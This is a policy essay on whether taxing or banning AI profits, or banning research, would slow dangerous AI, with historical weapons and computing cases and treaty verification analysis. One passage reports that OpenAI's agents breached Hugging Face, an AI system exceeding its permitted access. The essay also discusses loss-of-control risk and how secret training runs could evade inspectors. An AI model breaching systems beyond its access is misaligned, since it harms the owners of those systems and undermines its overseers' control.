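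Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion. That was far too little to cause abnormal growth in the overall budget. Private companies spent much more on AI, but mostly on things other than weapons.

The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and joint command systems is $58.5 billion, about 4% of the full $1.5 trillion request. That is up from $5 billion seven years earlier, or growth of about 42% a year before adjusting for inflation. However, the earlier figure counted only research and development, and Congress may refuse much of the new money. Without the $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", growth would be about 14% a year.

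Wallace's test, however, applies to military spending as a whole. If Congress approves a defence budget of about $1.07 trillion, the total will have grown by about 6% a year since 2020 before inflation, which is close to normal. Even the full request would raise that to only about 11%. Scharre is therefore probably still right that there is no arms race in the strict sense, although his argument that military AI spending is negligible no longer holds.

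It is also hard to check whether rivalry caused the growth, as Wallace requires. Companies have produced far better AI since 2021, and a ministry might spend more because there is more worth buying, which would make the increase partly a result of commercial development. The Pentagon's request is only about 7% of what the five largest technology investors plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Judged by money, commercial investment currently sets the pace of AI development. If that investment stopped, the Pentagon would have less to buy, and its AI budget might fall as a result or rise because it had to build its own systems.

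Scharre thought that military competition was dangerous even without an arms race, because armed forces might shorten testing to get new systems into use before a rival did. He gave an example from outside AI. Under schedule pressure, the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

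Private contractors built the Osprey, but the pressure the manager described came from a government budget. Removing commercial competition would not remove that kind of haste. Scharre also points out that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want reliable equipment, and that their equipment is often tougher than commercial versions. But they accept accidents as part of their work. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. An organisation used to such losses might be less alarmed by early failures of an AI system than a company with customers would be.

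### Whether China is racing to build human-level AI

The claim that armed forces would build dangerous AI anyway usually assumes that the Chinese government is trying to build it now. China clearly wants to lead in AI. A 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that the company aims to build artificial general intelligence. But Liang's statement does not show that the government is pursuing the same goal, and a country can lead in many uses of AI without being first to human-level systems.

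Recent Chinese policy has concentrated on practical uses of AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for using AI throughout industry, science and public services, and sets targets for how widely people and organisations should use AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030. At a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed applications and spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. A safety framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator in September 2025 includes loss of human control among the dangers of AI. A government could easily make such statements while running a secret programme, but they suggest that Chinese officials have at least considered the danger.

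Computing power is harder to fake than a policy statement. Huawei's slow construction at Horinger doesn't look like a crash programme, but it doesn't rule one out, because export controls have kept China short of chips. A government that badly wanted human-level AI but couldn't get the chips would look much like one that was less interested.

Chinese developers' heavy use of rented foreign computers is more revealing. Companies competing for customers would naturally rent them. A state that regarded frontier AI as a decisive weapon would be reluctant to let its best developers depend on machines that foreigners could inspect or switch off. On balance, the evidence suggests that China has several companies aiming for human-level AI and a government that mainly wants to use AI widely and avoid dependence on the United States. A secret military effort may also exist, but none of this evidence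 points to one.

If that reading is right, removing profit in both countries would slow China too, because much of its progress comes from companies. Removing profit only in the United States could instead speed up Chinese companies. They would have fewer American models to learn from, but they would also face less competition for customers worldwide, which might raise their expected profits.

American officials will act on their beliefs about China, and those beliefs may be wrong. Around the time of the White House accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even if the Chinese government had no interest in racing to human-level AI, it would struggle to convince American officials of that without letting Americans inspect its data centres. The two governments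 would have to start cooperating on safety before they could arrange such inspections.

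## Historical cases: weapons and computing programmes without a commercial market

Governments can now buy AI from companies or copy what the companies publish, so their present behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if nobody could profit from AI. Earlier programmes are better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union both built atomic bombs, which no private customer could buy. Both also wanted computers for their armed forces, but only the United States had a large commercial market for them.

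### The atomic bomb

The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, took about four years and employed 130,000 people, according to the World Science Festival. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, about 0.6% of what the Second World War cost the United States. The B-29 bomber cost more, according to Ortiz's *This WWII aviation program was more expensive than the Manhattan Project*.

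Scientists in Germany discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and within months physicists published evidence that this could set off a chain reaction. So by 1942 American officials knew roughly what kind of weapon they were paying for, and they feared that Germany would build it first. Most of the money went on huge plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium.

Private firms did much of the Manhattan Project's work under contract. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs and a fee of one dollar. DuPont didn't need to profit from the bomb, but it knew how to build such plants because it had spent decades selling chemicals. The project is therefore good evidence that a state can build a dangerous technology that has no market, but much weaker evidence that a state could do so without any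 commercial industry to draw on.

The Soviet Union had no private firms to hire, but it still tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Stalin had given the work top priority after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. The cost of the Soviet programme is hard to compare with that of the American one because Soviet officials set prices and prisoners did much of the construction.

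Those four years are the best historical support for the claim that a determined state would need only "a few years" to build dangerous AI. But Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work, and spies had given them details of the American plutonium design, which they copied closely for their first test.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had no working example to copy when it set out to create machine intelligence in 1983. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. It argued that coping with uncertainty in combat demanded far more of computers than civilian work did, which was a reason not to wait for companies to develop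 the technology.

By 1993 the agency had spent about $1 billion, according to the historians Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*. It never got the general machine intelligence it wanted, and the individual projects had mixed results:

- DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued with vehicles of their own, one of which relied on a laptop from outside the programme.
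- It also cancelled the pilot's assistant, after producing some useful components.
- The navy received two planning programs from the battle management project.
- Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, but computer vision disappointed. So did expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists.
- A logistics program called DART, added later, helped American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. By some accounts it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative.

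Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative "failed for want of connection". DARPA had planned to develop chips, computer designs, AI software and military applications side by side, then join them together. That approach works when engineers already have the parts or can easily get them, as they did for the Apollo spacecraft, but many of the parts DARPA needed still had to be invented. Managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work, none of which lasted, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made the task harder.

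Politics added to the problems of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, won funding for it by promising specific applications. Robert Kahn, who conceived the initiative, thought research was too uncertain for such promises, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

With hindsight, the computers were also far too weak. DARPA wanted machines that could carry out ten billion instructions a second, and later aimed for a trillion operations a second. Even at the later target speed, a computer would need about 670,000 years to perform the calculations that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Better management could not have closed that gap, which chip makers closed over the following decades, largely by selling to businesses, households and video game players. A different route to machine intelligence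 might have needed less computing, but nobody has found one that reaches today's abilities on 1993 hardware.

The closest comparison is Japan's Fifth Generation programme, another government attempt to build intelligent machines in the same decade. Roland and Shiman write that it helped Japan's computer industry but did not put the country ahead of the United States. They partly credit chip makers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry, whose computer graphics set the world standard, for the American lead.

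Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year. As a share of national income, this was about one two-hundredth of peak spending on the Manhattan Project. A military can therefore want machine intelligence, say so publicly, and still spend very little on it. Because the budget was so small, Strategic Computing's failure doesn't show what a crash programme could have done.

### Integrated circuits

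An integrated circuit puts many transistors and other components on one piece of material, usually silicon. In the late 1950s, all three American armed services were trying to shrink their electronics, but they missed this solution. The Army alone spent $26 million on its Micromodule programme. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working circuit in 1958 without government funding, though the company knew the military was interested (Slomovic, 1988, *Anteing Up*). Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture such circuits in quantity.

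Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits, and IBM decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. The Air Force was easier to persuade. According to War on the Rocks, Texas Instruments built the Air Force two equivalent computers, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. Large-scale production began after NASA chose the circuits for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

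| Year | Total US sales of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |
| 1974 | 1,204 | About 240 | 20% |
| 1978 | 2,080 | About 210 | 10% |

The figures up to 1968 come from Slomovic, and the later ones from Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). Mowery's figures for the government's share in the mid-1960s are lower than Slomovic's (55% against 72% for 1965). In both series, the government's share fell because commercial sales grew much faster than government purchases.

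Commercial sales also made military chips cheaper. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative semiconductor output cut production costs by 20% to 30%. If manufacturers had made only a tenth as many devices, roughly the government's share of sales in 1978, each would have cost about two to three times as much. A defence ministry could have paid that, but losing private research would have been more serious. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that $2 million of initial government money had led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies.

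Historians disagree about how much credit the military deserves. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* describes it as an entrepreneur that identified the obstacles and paid people to remove them. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that found almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. Both accounts could be true if the military was better at buying inventions than at choosing which ones to fund.

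The companies still expected to make money. Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize that encouraged Texas Instruments to risk its own funds. Military demand therefore worked through the profit motive, so a profit tax that covered defence contractors would make it harder for a ministry to get companies to take the same risks.

By the 1970s the best chips were commercial. Military buyers needed parts that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and wanted manufacturers to keep supplying them for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Chip companies had other customers who were bigger and easier to supply. The Pentagon responded in 1980 with a programme for Very High Speed Integrated Circuits, planned to last six years and cost slightly more than $200 million. It took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives, according to Mowery.

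Two years before the programme ended, Slomovic reported that it had met its early technical goals but that only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips. Managers of other weapons didn't want to risk using them. Intel had refused to take part and was about to release a commercial chip with more than a million transistors.

The Pentagon then began to support the commercial industry. From 1987 the federal government paid half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a group of American chip makers trying to improve their factories. DARPA was the main source of that money, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Supporters argued that defence orders alone could no longer sustain an American chip industry.

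### Soviet computing

The Soviet Union entered computing early, and the lack of a commercial market was not a serious obstacle for a few urgent military jobs. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, was working by 1951, a year after the first American ones (Goodman, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979). In January 1950 the government also started two secret, competing projects to build a large computer for military calculations. The armed forces received seven copies of the winning machine, Strela, which helped scientists design the hydrogen bomb, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015).

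The gap between Soviet and American computing widened as computers spread. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of one important model and its successor over about 15 years, while IBM made more than 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the American lead by late 1984 ranged from at least three years in memory chips to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. An intelligence estimate released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology about five years behind overall, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

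Goodman emphasises that Soviet computing lacked commercial customers. American companies already had large sales forces selling cash registers and adding machines to businesses, and those businesses' needs led to many improvements in computers. Soviet engineers had no such industry and little contact with foreign colleagues. CIA analysts also blamed rigid central planning, production quotas, and managers who gained little by taking risks.

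Production volume mattered too. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said that making chips in huge numbers had quickly exposed the faults in their production methods. Soviet factories had far fewer chances to find such faults.

Secrecy made this worse by often leading Soviet institutes to repeat work that others had already done. The American military took nearly the opposite approach. Mowery writes that it paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a 1951 meeting about the transistor. A classified AI programme today would probably be closer to the Soviet practice.

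Central planning can't be the whole explanation, because it also governed tank production. In 1988 a Pentagon study found that the Soviet Union matched or led the West in tanks and artillery, while the United States had a large advantage in data processing and microelectronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. The United States had a huge civilian market for computers but not for tanks. The comparison is imperfect. Computing changes faster than tank design, so slow officials do it more harm, and Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers to the Soviet Union.

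Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had demanded them, and that it must have decided not to. Soviet leaders came to value computing more over the following decade, partly because of military pressure from abroad. Soviet demand for military computers grew as foreigners showed what the machines could do, and in the United States much of that demonstration was commercial.

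### Whether AI is more like a bomb or a chip

Commerce matters to frontier AI for most of the same reasons it mattered to computing. Frontier AI depends on advanced chips, and commercial sales cover the cost of designing them. It also depends on customers to find faults and new applications. Frontier AI was useful to civilians from the start, whereas the first integrated circuits needed government buyers.

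AI could resemble the hydrogen bomb in that a state might need to build only one dangerous system, much as it needed only a few computers to design the bomb. The CIA judged in 1985 that Soviet leaders had enough computers for high-priority military projects that needed few machines, despite shortages almost everywhere else. But training a single frontier model takes a very large number of chips, a kind of product that the Soviet Union struggled to make in quantity. The comparison with the bomb is therefore much stronger if the state can seize chips that companies have already bought.

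People who expect only a short delay can also argue that companies have already done the hardest part. In 1983 nobody knew which method would produce machine intelligence, and DARPA placed much of its hope in expert systems. Today's developers have found a method that works and have published much of it. Officials seeking funding can point to a working product, and engineers can avoid years of failed experiments.

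This argument is persuasive for anything that current models can do. A state reproducing those capabilities would be much closer to the position of the Apollo engineers, who had most of their components, than to that of DARPA in 1983. The argument is less clearly persuasive for AI capable of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control. The Soviet bomb is a reasonable guide if developers can build such AI by training larger versions of existing systems, but Strategic Computing is probably a better one if they still need important new ideas.

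### The length of the delay

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and took four to seven years to copy American microprocessors. Its lag in other areas of computing was often longer. So a state that started with little hardware and few experienced staff might need four to ten years to reproduce a capability that others had already demonstrated, or less if it took over a working company.

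These lags occurred when a programme could copy others who stayed ahead of it. If every major country removed the profit from AI, a military programme could still learn from existing models, but it would have to make each further advance itself. The nearest precedent is DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which had not reached its goal after ten years. These cases don't set an upper limit on how long such a delay could last. If only one country removed the profit, its armed forces could still copy foreign companies.

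Choosing famous cases makes state programmes look more reliable than they are. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that people cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landings as proof of what concentrated research spending can do. People generally consider the federal energy research of the 1970s less successful, and far fewer cite it as a model.

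Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of its attempts. If 15 of 100 programmes succeeded, and people remembered every success but only one failure in five, they would remember 15 successes and 17 failures and conclude that such programmes work nearly half the time. DARPA deliberately takes on projects with a low chance of success, so its failure rate would overstate the risk for a wartime project based on known science.

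The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, faster than any other country that followed. Britain took seven years, France nearly 15 and China 19, partly because their governments decided later to build one. Germany did not build one during the war, although scientists there had discovered fission. Four years is therefore too short an estimate for a particular government. But if several capable states are trying, the relevant figure is how long the fastest one takes.

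Historians may also undercount successful programmes, because some were kept secret. The Soviet Union, for example, hid a large biological weapons programme for years. Decisions not to build something are even harder to find. Goodman could infer that the Soviet military lacked interest in computers only because American companies and armed forces had shown what computers could do.

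## The case for banning research instead

A ban on AI research would cover defence ministries, which would owe nothing under a profit tax. DuPont joined the Manhattan Project for a fee of one dollar, and the Soviet bomb programme had no private investors, so a profit tax could not have stopped either project. Banning the research could have, if both governments had agreed to a ban and complied with it.

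Compliance with a ban is also simpler to test than compliance with a tax on AI profits. Officials enforcing a limit on training need to know whether anyone has carried out a run above a certain size, which may be hard to discover. But a tax would require them to decide how much of Microsoft's or Amazon's income comes from AI, and the companies' accountants would try to minimize that figure. Moving income to a subsidiary could help a developer avoid the tax, but not the limit on training.

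The best reason to think a ban would be the easier course is that governments would not have to replace the profit motive across an economy. Companies could keep selling their existing models. The ban itself would remove most of the commercial incentive to build the prohibited systems, because nobody could legally sell them.

### What the proposals would limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the Future of Life Institute, proposed two caps in 2025. Under them, nobody could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The training cap is about 2.5 times the compute used to train Grok 3, and OpenAI could have reached it in about eight days with all the computing power it had at the end of 2025.

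Aguirre would add strict liability for AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable, so that its developers would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Liability works by threatening a company's profits, so it would have little effect on armed forces, and only the caps could restrain them. American law also bars claims over combat activities and often protects contractors who build to the government's specifications.

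The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, has drafted a much stricter treaty. It would ban research into better algorithms and new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a registered, monitored facility. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach the training limit. Governments, led by the United States and China, would promise to obey the limits themselves as well as enforce them on companies. MIRI accepts that the political will for this does not yet exist.

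The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The statement makes no exception for armed forces, but it does not explain how the ban would work or set specific rules for them to follow.

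The pacing proposals of 2026 ask for less than a ban. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, with a neutral party to check that every company complies. OpenAI's response, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

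By September some industry leaders thought that point had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed what misaligned systems might do with greater abilities. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this at once.
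- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid a deal.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Evaluators inside Anthropic would not see a defence ministry's programme, so only an agreement between governments could reach military projects. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other.

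Amodei does not support a ban. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that included speed limits, but it called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In the first essay, he promised that pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives worsen the danger, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

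In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government. Such a framework would slow the companies but would not restrict the Pentagon.

### Why governments might agree

Critics of a ban say a country would be foolish to stop while its rivals continued. After the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba is a commercial company, so a profit tax in China would affect it as much as a ban would. Other critics worry more about the Chinese state.

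In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept those critics' usual premises but draw the opposite conclusion. The premises are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

If so, a rival that sees an American project nearing completion has good reason to attack the data centres before it is finished. The United States would avoid that danger in only three cases. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

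Even if the project survives, a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat an owner who loses control of it. A decisive lead probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals would match gradual gains, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system stays under control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.

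Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

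A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect a payoff of 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so inspectors would need to provide only a little reassurance. But this result depends heavily on the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. If that were 9 instead of 2, each country would have to be at least 50% confident in the other. If it were above 10, no amount of confidence would make restraint better.

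An official who thinks AI is easy to control would place a very high value on racing alone. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't settle the matter for that official. They also address only people who expect AI to provide a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to spread through armies gradually, as electricity did, has less reason to race but also less reason to sign a treaty.

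### The moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues turn the same disagreement into numbers. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. If the winner paused, there is none, but pausing costs speed. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
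- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win.
- The capability gap determines q, the rival's chance of winning if both states do the same thing.
- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, though in the formulas it measures how far luck decides the winner.
- s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85.

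With B = (1 − s)/σ, a state whose rival pauses should also pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is still the better choice when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

The figures below come from these formulas. W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the rivals are equal, except where the table gives a different value.

| Case | Cost of losing control at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
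|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Follower facing a leader with a 73% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first case, two equal rivals can sustain a pause if each thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above a ratio of 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Between the two ratios, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Losing control could mean human extinction, so 1.6 is a low threshold for anyone who believes the risk is real.

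The follower is harder to satisfy than the leader, because it could overtake a paused leader by continuing to race. This is a problem for American officials who want a deal that preserves the US lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and recommends using the threat of throttling to get China to accept a mutual deal.

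Roussel and colleagues call the cautious option a moratorium, but in their model somebody still safely builds superintelligence after both states pause. The result supports a slow and careful race more than a permanent ban. The model also leaves out domestic politics, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Aguirre co-wrote the paper, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

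Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of government safety institutes that followed. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In September 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping, both governments dismissed calls for a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Trump's view that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a Chinese spokesman's complaint about "fear-mongering". According to Amodei's November essay, the White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful, but it would not limit AI development.

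### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Even if nobody cheated, a ban would lose its main advantage over a profit tax if governments exempted their own security services. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. But a ban can cover armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemical weapons for every party's military, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

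If the ban did cover armed forces, inspectors would have to find any secret projects. How easily they could find them depends on how much computing a forbidden run needs. The next table assumes runs of 100 days, Berg and Ho's figures for chip speed, and OpenAI's ratio of electricity to computing at the end of 2025.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed | Electricity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
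| MIRI's limit | 10²⁴ | 150 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,100 | 3.3 |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 58,000 | 64 |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | 150,000 | 160 |

Satellites can find the larger sites without the owner's permission, as Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre showed. But the chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 3's would fit inside that estimate's margin of error. A cluster at MIRI's limit uses less power than many office buildings, so satellites would not identify it.

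A photograph also cannot show what chips are doing. Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about six months to reach Aguirre's cap but less than five hours to reach MIRI's. An annual visit would therefore be nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's cap. Inspectors would need to watch the machines continuously or rely on devices built into the chips to record their activity. Nobody has yet operated such a system between hostile governments.

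Tracking chips from the factory is more promising, because only a few companies can make advanced ones. But a new registry would not cover chips already in use, and one in every 5,000 of those running at the end of 2025 would be enough for someone violating the ban to repeat GPT-4's training run. Smugglers have also evaded export controls. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

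josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, separates methods that one country can use alone, such as satellites, from those that need the other side's cooperation. Cooperation is difficult because inspections reveal other secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly for this reason. A state must show enough to prove that it is complying but not so much that it weakens its own defences. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements are most likely when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet woven into the economy and armed forces.

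General-purpose AI fails both conditions. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet them, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They suggest keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the clusters without seeing the military systems. Their argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the most advanced models are developed directly from commercial ones and companies use the same chips for training and for serving customers. Katzke and Futerman also warn that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing.

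Better algorithms are a serious problem for a ban even if every government is honest at first. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, roughly the pace that Epoch AI researchers have estimated for language models. If dangerous AI needs 10²⁸ FLOP when the ban begins, the requirement would fall below Aguirre's cap in about two years and below MIRI's limit in a little over eight. Halving the rate of improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, would double both periods. This is why MIRI wants to ban research into algorithms as well. Such research leaves fewer traces than data centres do, although many new ideas would still need large experiments to show that they worked.

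The last objection, that a ban stops only those who obey it, is largely right for a ban in one country. In the calculation from Gan's equations, a follower left to race alone still completed takeoff in about four years. A treaty that both countries joined would do more, even if one of them cheated. A secret project with 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025 could train a model of about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, around a tenth of what OpenAI's whole fleet could have managed. Nobody knows how much computing dangerous AI requires, so it is unclear whether this would slow a secret project enough.

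### How earlier bans fared

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons, with no exception for armed forces, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its own, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

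In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, gave the first detailed account from inside the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent for an AI ban. The treaty's rule was clear, but violations were hard to detect because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. A data centre training a forbidden model would likewise look like one serving customers, although a large AI project would need far more electricity than Biopreparat's laboratories did, which might make it easier to find. The case also supports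 protecting whistleblowers, since a defector revealed the Soviet programme after two decades of outside observation had failed to do so.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for nuclear material at declared sites, which makes cheating slower and riskier.

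Nuclear inspections have missed violations. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. It then sought wider powers to look beyond declared sites. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty.

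The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker model for AI than its record suggests, because it let the five countries that already had bombs keep them. Those five included the United States and China, the countries an AI ban most needs to restrain. The treaty does show that an inspected civilian industry can exist alongside a ban on its most dangerous use, so long as a scarce physical material separates the two. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but unlike uranium, a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds.

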